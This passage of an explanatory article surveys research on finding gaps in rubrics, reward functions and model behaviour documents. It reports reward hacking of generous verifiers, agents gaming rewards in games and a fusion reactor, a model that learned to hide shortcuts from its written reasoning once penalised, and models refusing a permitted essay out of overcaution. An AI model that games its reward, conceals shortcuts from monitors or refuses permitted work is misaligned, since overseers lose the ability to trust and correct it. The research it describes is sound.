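The weak specification scores 1/4 and the stronger one 3/4. The last row shows that the stronger specification still lacks a rule for empty lists. With that rule, it would reject all four wrong outputs.

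The test also found gaps in specifications that people might assume are complete. One program searches a list for a name and reports whether it is there. The dataset's reference specification required any reported match to exist, but set no condition for reporting no match. A program that always answered "not found" would have satisfied it. The specification rejected only two of eight wrong outputs.

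Huang and colleagues also used the score as a reward to train language models to write specifications. Half of the reward depended on the share of wrong outputs that a specification rejected, and a model could earn this half only if Dafny had proved the specification sound. They tested the models on 232 programs that were longer than most in the training data. For the largest model, the average share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 18.2 to 24.3 per cent, and the share of its attempts that Dafny could verify nearly doubled, to 10.4 per cent. Both figures are low, but they improved together, partly because Dafny relies on the specification of one part of a program when it checks the parts that use it.

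The soundness requirement was essential. When the researchers removed it from the training of a smaller model, the share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 22.2 to 29.4 per cent, but fewer specifications passed the verifier than before training. A specification can easily reject wrong outputs by rejecting nearly everything, so a test of this kind also has to check that correct outputs are accepted.

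A perfect score does not prove that a specification is complete, because the test uses only about a dozen wrong outputs per program. The test also treats the program's own outputs as correct, so the score measures how well the specification matches the code rather than what the programmer wanted. If the program for finding the largest number had a bug that made it skip the last item, a "complete" specification would describe the bug exactly.

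Still, the method is cheap. Huang and colleagues made more than 58,000 tests for about $250. They could do this because their programs always give the same output for the same input, so changing the output always makes it wrong. But a medical question has many good answers, and changing a sentence in one may make it worse, better or merely different, so someone who knows medicine has to judge the change.

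## Checking rubrics and behaviour documents for gaps

A developer can work out what a driving reward implies for a crash because the reward is a formula, but two careful readers may disagree about what a behaviour document, written in prose, implies for a given request. Researchers test for this ambiguity by giving difficult requests to several language models and looking for the requests on which the answers diverge. They assume that a clear document would have led the models to similar answers.

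### Setting one value against another

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a very large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They started from 3,307 values that other researchers had found in real conversations with Claude, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values, and language models wrote a user request for each pair that forced a trade-off between the two. The models then rewrote each request to lean heavily towards one value or the other. One rewritten request asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. The final set contained more than 410,000 requests, of which about 300,000 were clearly distinct.

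Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. To score the answers, Claude 4 Opus wrote a range of possible responses for each value, from strongly opposing it (0) to strongly favouring it (6). A model then matched each real answer to the closest point on the range.

Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores, which shows how spread out they are, and used whichever of the two values had the wider spread. If five models score 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, the standard deviation is about 0.5. If they score 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, it is about 1.8. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high, which requires at least two models to be three or more points apart. On over 220,000 requests, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly, and on over 70,000, most of the models diverged substantially.

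The researchers tested whether disagreement points to faults in a document by using five OpenAI models, which all learned from the same Model Spec. Three judging models (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole April 2025 version and marked each answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if most of the judges marked it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed on 9.7 per cent of the requests with the highest disagreement and 0.7 per cent of those with the lowest.

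These figures depend heavily on the judges. If one objection is enough to fail an answer, the 9.7 per cent becomes 49.4 per cent. The judges agreed with each other on about 72 per cent of 5,000 answers, which sounds respectable. But on average they failed 40 per cent of the answers, and judges who failed 40 per cent at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52 per cent of the time. A statistic called Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

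(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42.

The judges therefore covered 42 per cent of the distance between chance and perfect agreement, which researchers usually call moderate.

In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. One grader, o3, passed the answer because nothing in it was false. The other, Claude 4 Sonnet, failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. The Model Spec required factual accuracy but did not specify whether an omission could violate that requirement.

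### Contradictions, ambiguities and ties

For some requests, no response could comply with every rule in the Model Spec, which instructed models to assume that users have good intentions but also restricted harmful content. When information could serve either legitimate research or an attack, and the list of restricted content did not mention the risk, answering broke the safety rules, while refusing broke the rule about good intentions.

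Other requests exposed wording that different models interpreted differently. In one, a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer stressed fairness and another stressed the market. Both were reasonable, but both failed for not taking an objective point of view. An objective answer is hard to define here, since any advice has to give some weight to both fairness and profit.

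Very different answers could also all pass. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused, and the judges found all the answers compliant. This is the same problem as the two medical answers that tied on every criterion. If OpenAI thinks the more helpful refusal is better, its document left out something it wanted. The models' disagreement drew attention to these answers, but a person still had to decide that the difference mattered.

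OpenAI has since changed the document, so these results describe an older version. According to Infobae, the October 2026 version still tells models to approach questions objectively. It also lets users explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but says a model should not infer one from what it thinks the person wants to hear. This clarifies when a model may take sides, but not what a neutral answer about prices would be. Mowshowitz points out that the new version's five values often conflict, so another stress test would probably still find contradictions.

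### Disagreement without a gap

Models can disagree for many reasons other than a gap in a document. The twelve models came from four companies with different aims, so a difference between Claude and Gemini is weak evidence of a gap in OpenAI's Model Spec. Some differences came from other safeguards. Claude 4 Opus refused to outline a course of study in synthetic biology, apparently because a separate filter for biological risks blocked it. Some larger models refused to write harmless code because it used the "unsafe" feature of the Rust programming language, while smaller versions wrote it. Sometimes one model behaved badly, as when Grok 4 told an undecided voter whom to vote for.

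Comparing only models that learned from the same document removes the first problem but not the others. A failure by all five OpenAI models is better evidence of a fault in the document, but they could also have all learned the same wrong thing in training. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues say this broke the Model Spec's rule that no topic is off limits, and blame a tension between that rule and the one about accuracy. A simpler explanation is that the document allowed the essay and training had made the models too cautious to write it. The models' answers alone don't show which explanation is right.

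The same difficulty would affect a test of the new Model Spec today because, as CNA reports, OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect it.

Hard requests may also cause both disagreement and failure, even if the document is clear. Zhang and colleagues read selected examples and confirmed that some joint failures came from problems in the Model Spec, but the 9.7 per cent includes all joint failures, whether or not a gap in the document caused them.

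The way researchers pose a choice also affects the results. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values in the abstract and then to choose between actions in concrete dilemmas. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, they did so in at least 48 per cent of cases, and some did so nearly every time. For one Llama model, allowing these answers raised the correlation between its abstract and concrete rankings from about 0.2 to 0.7. When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested could answer freely, but many of the requests pushed them to take a side, so some of the disagreement may be between models that had no strong leaning either way.

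*Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) explains that engineers who test network software usually assume the specification is right, so if a program departs from it, they blame the program. The paper's system first checks whether the specification determines what a program should do, and only then compares programs to confirm a gap. The same order would help with behaviour documents, because a developer who first found a question that the text leaves open would have a better reason to blame the text when models then disagreed about it.

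### Who decides when principles conflict

Suppose a chatbot's principles are to be accurate, to refer people to experts and to reduce anxiety, and a user tells it they feel tired and can't concentrate. Telling the user to see a doctor follows the principle about experts, while reassuring them follows the one about anxiety. Anyone judging which answer is better has to choose between those two principles.

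Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often this happens. They used two public datasets in which people had chosen the better of two answers, and 21 principles from an earlier project. For each principle, GPT-4o judged which answer followed it better, if either did. The result for each pair of answers was one of three:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
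- Conflict: some principles favour one answer and some favour the other.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. Developers can't easily remove these conflicts by rewriting the principles. More principles would cover more pairs but tend to create new conflicts, while narrower principles would conflict less but leave more pairs uncovered.

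Where there was a consensus, people also went against it in 28.9 per cent of cases in one dataset and 14.4 per cent in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) prefers to call them cases of people misreading or ignoring the text, and concludes that the principles people write down can differ a lot from those they enforce.

Neither description seems quite fair to the people who made the choices, because the researchers picked the 21 principles afterwards. Some people may have cared about something the list omits, some may have been careless, and GPT-4o may have misjudged what a principle required. We can't separate these explanations from the study, but comparing principles with human choices could reveal an aim missing from the list. If many people prefer the same answer when no principle favours either one, the list is incomplete.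 One person's choice isn't enough to show this, because someone who has to choose between two equally good answers will still pick one.

### Writing longer definitions

Another way to reduce discretion is to write definitions so detailed that little remains to decide. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, did this at Cisco for three kinds of harmful content: harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Their definition of harassment is more than 300 lines long and includes decision rules, exceptions and worked examples.

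Six models labelled 1,200 real ChatGPT conversations for each category, once using a one-paragraph definition and once using the long one. After adjusting for how common harmful conversations are, Berlin and Swanda estimated that GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations with the short definition and 0.4 with the long one. This 57-fold drop was the largest they found, but the absolute change was small because most conversations are harmless and the two models already agreed on almost 98 per cent of all conversations with the short definition.

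Berlin and Swanda look for gaps in the definition by examining the remaining disagreements. A model traces each disagreement to a section of the definition and drafts an amendment. A person accepts, changes or rejects it, and the models then relabel the same conversations. Berlin and Swanda insist on using models from several companies because models from one family share biases, so they may agree because they fill a gap in the same way. Using several companies' models makes this less likely but does not rule it out, since models of the same generation may also share biases.

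Even with the long definitions, the three strongest models disagreed with each other 191 times. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample of these disagreements and found that most were truly ambiguous. The models cited real but different provisions. For example, a rule about slurs could clash with an exception for educational discussion. Many cases depended on how suspicious to be of the user. The definitions addressed this by specifying a high or moderate level of caution, but the models interpreted these levels differently.

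The long definitions also brought the models' labels closer to experts' rulings, so the models were not just agreeing more often on wrong answers. But agreement can't confirm every ruling in a definition. For instance, these definitions exclude hostility towards an AI system, and models can apply that exclusion consistently whether or not the company wants it. Berlin and Swanda also acknowledge that some disagreements do not point to a real gap, and that comparing models may miss rare cases.

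### Attacking a rubric before training

All of these comparisons reveal a flaw only if it happens to appear in somebody's answer. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a system that deliberately looks for flaws. In one example, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

In each round, an attacker model writes an answer meant to meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes its defect. The verifier checks that the answer gets full marks. A quality judge, which does not see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and serious. If it is, another model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the defect. The system keeps the change only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer model agrees that the other valid criteria are intact.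 It stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. Given the medical rubric, the attacker might well produce the answer with the false sentence about alcohol.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of questions. Each question had a better and a worse answer, and they counted how often a rubric scored the better one higher. They also tested the method with parts left out.

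| How the model produced the rubric | Better answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| Directly from the question | 70.1% |
| Revised after describing possible flaws, without writing an answer | 71.7% |
| Revised after writing an answer that met the rubric, without aiming for flaws | 72.8% |
| Revised after writing flawed answers that got full marks | 77.1% |

The best competing method reached 74.0 per cent. Asking a model to criticise its own rubric helped little, perhaps because the model then corrected flaws that were not real and penalised good answers. An actual answer that gets full marks despite a serious defect is much better evidence that the rubric needs changing.

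On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, which suggests that the system mostly rewrote vague criteria and added few new ones. The system can also miss defects because the same underlying model writes the attacks, judges their quality and repairs the rubric. If that model has not learned that two drugs interact, it is unlikely to use the interaction in an attack or to recognise it as a defect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

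### Giving the checker more than the rubric's author had

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by giving the checker information that the rubric's writer lacks. Its 169 tasks press for a conclusion that the supplied documents do not support. Each task has a certificate listing what an honest answer must and must not claim. A model writes a rubric without seeing the certificate, and an attacker writes an answer intended to score well on the rubric. The attack succeeds if the answer violates the certificate but scores at least as high as an honest one.

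In one task, the question required a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and gave no such probability. But one criterion in the rubric gave full credit for answering 0.0 per cent, as if a lack of evidence meant that the drug had no effect. An answer of 0.0 per cent scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents gave no basis for a number scored 36.

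Attacks succeeded on between 8 and 26 per cent of 150 tasks, depending on which of 11 models wrote the rubrics. On 45 especially hard tasks, attacks never succeeded against rubrics based on the certificates. Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. On the hard tasks, it reduced the success rate of attacks against Claude Sonnet 5's rubrics from 67 to 49 per cent.

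The exact rates are less reliable than the examples. Qin and colleagues kept one set of rubrics, answers and scores but changed the model that checked answers against the certificates. The number of attacks judged successful on the 45 tasks rose from 15 to 34 with one replacement model and to 30 with another. The certificates also had gaps. An early one, about vitamin D, ruled out claiming that the evidence showed a benefit but allowed a confident claim that there was none, although the evidence was too weak for either. The researchers corrected it after they saw an answer that exploited the omission.

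### Aims that nobody wrote down

These methods find conflict and ambiguity relatively easily, because both tend to lead models to give different answers or allow an answer that follows the wording but fails the task. An aim that nobody thought to include may have neither effect. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the judges compared answers with the Model Spec, so an answer that harmed an unwritten aim could still pass. The requests were based on values that Claude had already expressed in conversations, so they were unlikely to involve an aim missing from those conversations.

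Suppose a company would strongly object to its chatbot making pupils worse at writing over a school year, but its behaviour document does not mention this. A pupil asks for help with an essay, and all twelve models improve it in much the same way. Judges who read the document pass every answer. An attacker looking for a defect in one answer would find nothing wrong either, because the harm comes from getting this kind of help repeatedly over the year.

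Finding such an aim takes judgement from outside the document. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec. The respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. People like these can raise an aim that the document's writers overlooked, but they may need a prompt, as the business students did when listing their own aims. To think of the harm to pupils' writing, they would probably have to consider a whole year of the chatbot's help rather than one improved essay.

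## What training against the criteria reveals

Training also searches for answers that score well, far more persistently than RubricArmor's few rounds of attacks do. A developer can therefore test a set of criteria by training a model on them and then judging the model's answers some other way. The training score can't be used for this because it goes up whether or not the answers get better.

Mahmoud and colleagues used this approach to separate the harm done by bad marking from the harm done by an incomplete rubric. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 scientific ones. In each field they did one run with the cheap verifier GPT-4o-mini and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also marked the answers, but its marks had no effect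 on training.

### A verifier that marks too generously

The panel used the same rubrics as the verifier, so any difference between their scores had to come from how they applied the criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the model had just begun to earn credit for. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members marked as unmet.

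With the cheap verifier, the share of the model's newly gained credit that was undeserved rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the better verifier, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not climb. Models with two and four times as many parameters learned to exploit the cheap verifier just as readily.

Scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors, followed the same pattern. The model scored 0.214 before training. Training with the weaker verifier raised its score to a peak of 0.293, which then slipped to 0.277. Training with the better verifier raised it to 0.319, and it stayed close to that. The weaker verifier's own score kept rising almost to the last step, so developers relying on it would have had no reason to stop training.

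Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign than running a panel of three expensive models throughout training. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how probable it found those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the more the model has absorbed the rubric's requirements. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

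### A rubric that leaves things out

The researchers looked for gaps in the rubric by comparing the original model's answers with those of the model trained in the medical run with the better verifier. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it judged without it.

Poor marking can't explain this reversal, because the panel itself applied the rubric and found that the trained model met it better. The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

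| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and they contained more false claims. This seems to be mainly because they contained more claims overall. When answers to a given question met more of the criteria that asked for content, they tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. If one claim in ten is false, a patient reads one false claim in an answer with 10 claims and three in an answer with 30.

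None of the other measures indicated a problem. In this run, the HealthBench score did not fall and the measure intended as a warning sign kept improving to the end, because both depend on how well the model meets a list of criteria.

Overall quality fell in all four runs, but less with the better verifier. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weaker verifier and 0.95 with the better one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

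The judges without the rubric still had some criteria, however. Their instructions named five qualities, told them to pay special attention to factual correctness, and said that a long answer with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate one. Most doctors would probably agree with these priorities, but the result depends partly on them. Judges told to value thoroughness might have scored the trained model higher.

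### Why faults are harder to list than virtues

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted nearly 13,000 of the medical criteria by what the verifier had to look for. Criteria that require something to be present, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Those that require something to be absent, such as an invented fact, carried 8.6 per cent, and the rest fitted neither group. After training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which a model can often meet by adding a stock sentence about seeing a doctor.

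Someone writing a rubric can read a good answer and list what it contains. Listing the possible faults of bad answers is much harder because there are so many. An answer about a drug's dose, for example, could give any number of incorrect doses, and it could also be rambling, overconfident or slightly off the point.

The obvious remedy, a general criterion such as "contains no false statements", requires the verifier to check every claim in the answer, while a presence criterion only requires it to find one. If the general criterion is pass-or-fail, an answer that already contains one false statement also loses no more points for a second, and the extra sentence may earn credit under other criteria.

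This plausibly explains why the answers got worse, but the evidence for it is a correlation. Testing this would require training models on rubrics with different proportions of the two kinds of criteria and comparing the results.

A comparison on HealthBench does not provide such a test, because the model had still been trained on the original rubrics. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5 per cent of their weight to absence criteria, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points there. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 57 per cent of the prompts where both kinds of judging produced a winner. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the weaker effect with the better-balanced rubrics. But judges who never see a rubric can't be influenced by its balance, so the different questions are a likelier reason for their milder verdict.

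The judges are also models, and each set-up had only one training run. Medical and scientific experts did check how the panel marked individual criteria, and agreement was about 80 on a 100-point scale. This agreement supports the finding about generous marking more than the finding about gaps, because the latter depends on the panel's overall preference between two answers.

### Making criteria stand or fall together

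*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal in another model, Qwen3-4B, but attributes much of it to adding up the points. After training on medical rubrics, the model's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of criteria, agreed on by doctors and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. One required the answer not to bury the advice to get medical help in a long text.

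When a rubric adds up points, a model that misses the one decision that matters can make up the lost points by meeting easier criteria. The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels its points if the answer commits a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care.

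Suppose the drug (weight 5) and the dose (weight 3) in the medical rubric form one group, and the advice to see a doctor (weight 2) forms another. The answer that leaves out the dose now scores 0.2 instead of 0.7, because naming the drug gets no credit without the dose. If the first group has a failure clause about dangerous advice, an answer that meets all three criteria but adds the false sentence about alcohol also scores 0.2, instead of 1.0.

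| Training reward | Doctors' criteria | Question-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Added up, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Whole list judged at once | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers hardly helped, so length alone was not the problem. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that how they are combined matters. A judge who read the whole list and gave one score did as well as ProRubric, so requiring every criterion to hold may not be essential.

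Missing criteria could account for much of the other two thirds of the loss. The doctors' criteria included things that the training rubrics did not, such as making the urgent advice easy to find. Adding up points may make a model sacrifice more of what the rubric omitted, in which case both explanations are right. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to add the missing criteria to an ordinary rubric and train again.

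The researchers also showed that a developer could have spotted the bad incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. When the reward added up points, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless, risky test changed the score by only 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as rephrasing an answer changed it. With ProRubric, the extra item raised the score by 2.2 points, the needless test lowered it by 5.8 and the deletion lowered it by 2.2.

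After training with ProRubric, the model still scores well below the untrained model on the doctors' criteria. ProRubric still adds the groups' scores together, so the model can gain by writing more, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. The paper points out that the untrained model did well partly by giving cautious answers that missed most of the question-specific criteria. Judges who saw no rubric disagreed about whether the ProRubric model was better than the untrained one.

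Such disagreements can be very large. In science, two judges compared the untrained model with the one trained on added-up criteria, again without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2 per cent of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3 per cent. A developer who had used only one of these judges would have been confident in a conclusion that might have been wrong.

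### Scoring on a random part of the list

Another fix treats reward hacking as a form of overfitting to one fixed rubric, an idea Shan and Shao also propose. Many rubrics repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized", so a model that learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary can earn those points whatever the rest of the answer contains.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30 or 50 per cent of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All the answers to a question were graded on the same shortened rubric, so the comparison between them stayed fair. On average, this leaves each answer's relative advantage unchanged. But it adds noise, especially for answers that owe their lead to a single criterion, which may be why it discourages tricks. The researchers offer this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

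Two judges scored the training runs: the cheap GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the reward, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the ordinary medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's climbed to 72 per cent. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model on benchmarks that were not part of training.

| | Best score | Average late in training |
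|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, half removed | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half removed | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Removing criteria barely changes the best score, so it mostly helps a developer who trains for too long. It slows the later decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. In medicine, removing 60 per cent of the criteria gave slightly worse results than removing none.

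Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being removed, both are removed only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, at least one remains and still rewards the same trick. Removing similar criteria together improved the results further.

The more important limit is that both judges grade against a list of criteria. Models had more trouble fooling the cheap judge in the experiment, but that result is little evidence about aims that no criterion mentions. No random selection from the medical rubric's three criteria would penalise the false sentence about alcohol.

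### What watching the system can catch

Some gaps are obvious as soon as someone watches the trained system. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 surprising results from more than 100 researchers, including the boat race. Many are described in previously unpublished first-hand accounts.

In the clearest case of an omitted criterion, a team used reinforcement learning to control the magnetic coils that hold the plasma in place in a fusion reactor. The controller succeeded partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists who ran it asked the team not to use the controller again. Any of the physicists could have said beforehand that the machine should not break, but nobody had thought to. The team then retrained the controller without access to those coils.

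In the strategy game StarCraft II, researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields, some of which grow back. The agents learned to leave enemies with these shields alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. In experiments without this reward, the agents left the area they were supposed to control, and the game's own program then took over their units and fought well. The rewards were rising, and the researchers thought training was going to plan until they looked at what the agents were doing.

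A case from the game NetHack is more worrying for anyone who wants to use training to test reward criteria. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, but the reward only checked whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent. One agent passed this check 40 per cent of the time, far better than earlier methods, without leaving the first level. It ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters look like other characters, and waited until one of them looked like the Oracle.

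Earlier algorithms had trained on this task without finding the trick. The new agent was guided by a language model's judgments about what progress in NetHack looks like, and the researchers suspect that this made it explore more deeply. The reward had the same flaw during the earlier runs, so those runs were poor evidence that it was sound.

Because Dharna and colleagues chose surprising cases, their collection can't show how common such failures are. It also contains only failures that somebody noticed. The physicists recognised the strain on their coils at once, but harm that builds up slowly or happens out of sight would be less likely to appear in such a collection.

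### A gap planted on purpose

In most of these cases, nobody could measure how far the score had diverged from the aim. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a tiny environment where that gap can be measured. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. It can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty.

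| What happens to a piece of dirt | Sensor's gain | Dirt in the bin | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers it to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot covers it with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot picks it up but never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the sensor's gain equals the dirt in the bin plus the cost, so the same is true of the totals, whatever the robot does. The cost is therefore exactly how much the sensor overstates the cleaning. If the sensor's gain is 4 and a hard limit keeps the cost to at most 1, the robot must have put at least three pieces of dirt in the bin.

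A robot trained on the sensor alone scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor and delivered nothing. A second robot, which lost points for each unit of cost, also scored 23 but delivered two pieces and covered none. The second robot also had demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of the experience it learned from at each step, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

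The published figures also contain slips. Both robots started from the same map and finished at 23, so their gains should be equal, but the paper gives 2 for the first and 3 for the second. It also reports that the second robot abandoned no dirt, but that robot had a cost of 1 and did no covering, so it must have been carrying a piece when time ran out. These slips don't affect the proof.

Osei could measure this exactly because he designed the gap and could list every way to produce a false sensor reading. If the robot could also push dirt off the edge of the grid, the sensor would register a cleaner square, the bin would stay empty, and the measurement would be zero. Developers with an incomplete rubric face this problem because they can only measure the tricks they already know about.

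### Rewards that suit one algorithm

When training exposes a gap between the reward and what the developer wants, the developer usually changes the reward and trains again. All eight of the self-driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues adjusted the weights or terms of the reward until their algorithm drove satisfactorily.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) warns that a reward tuned by trial and error can overfit, so that it suits only the algorithm the developer tested it with. Suppose a developer raises the penalty for collisions until one algorithm drives well. That algorithm may explore so little that it never discovers a loophole, such as driving back and forth to collect points for progress. The developer sees good driving and keeps the reward, but a better algorithm then finds the loophole, much as the new agent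 did in NetHack.

Each round of tuning also weakens the test, because good behaviour in the final run is partly due to the developer changing the reward until that behaviour appeared. A fairer test would be to train a different algorithm, preferably a more capable one, on the finished reward and observe it in situations that weren't used for tuning.

### Penalties that hide the fault

A new penalty can also make a fault harder to see without making it rarer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it writes while working out an answer. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

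Anyone who counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have thought the penalty was a great success. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The same risk arises whenever a developer penalizes the same evidence used to detect a fault. If a developer adds a criterion against false statements to the medical rubric, the model may learn to make fewer false statements, or to phrase them so that the verifier misses them. The verifier's score would rise either way, so the developer could have a doctor check a sample of the claims to find out which happened.

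## Whether any test can show that criteria are complete

A doctor who checks a sample of the trained model's answers can find a gap in the rubric but can't show that there are none. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) describes this situation using the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a test can refute a scientific theory but never prove one. Navaie treats safety claims as conjectures that have to survive severe tests.

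There are four arguments that more or better tests can't remove the remaining doubt, at least for systems that do open-ended work. Each has a reply that leaves developers something useful to test.

### A judge with the same gap

A rubric's scores can't show what the rubric leaves out, so it has to be checked by a separate judge, such as a doctor or another model. That judge can miss the same things as whoever wrote the rubric. If both miss a drug interaction, they will agree about the answer, and the developer will take their agreement as a sign that the rubric is complete.

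More judges help only if they miss different things. Suppose each of three doctors overlooks a certain fault 30 per cent of the time. If their oversights are independent, all three miss it 0.3³ = 2.7 per cent of the time. But if they all learned from a textbook that omits that fault, the second and third doctors will miss it when the first does.

Some proposed methods assume that this problem does not arise. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) points out that debate's formal guarantees depend on the judge being correct and unbiased. Outside checks also seem to be uncommon in alignment research. In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attack on its main claim, though such a small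 sample, coded by one person, gives only a rough idea.

The best reply is that a judge can notice a fault without having thought of it in advance. People recognise many aims they fail to list, and they often form new criteria while grading. The fusion physicists, for example, objected to the strain on their machine as soon as they saw it. A judge who would have forgotten the same criteria as the rubric's author can therefore still catch much of what the author forgot.

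This reply works well for faults that are visible in the output. It does little for harm that appears later, such as a pupil's declining ability to write, or for errors that nobody on the panel knows enough to notice. Developers can catch more of the delayed harm by showing judges what happened after people followed the advice, and more of the unnoticed errors by recruiting judges with different training. Even with both remedies, they can't tell when they have found every fault.

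### Rare answers and strong optimisers

Now suppose the judge is perfect and recognises every fault on sight. The judge still sees only some of the answers. Say that one possible answer in 1,000 exploits a gap in the rubric and scores higher than any honest answer. If the developer draws 300 answers at random for the judge to read, the chance that none of them exploits the gap is

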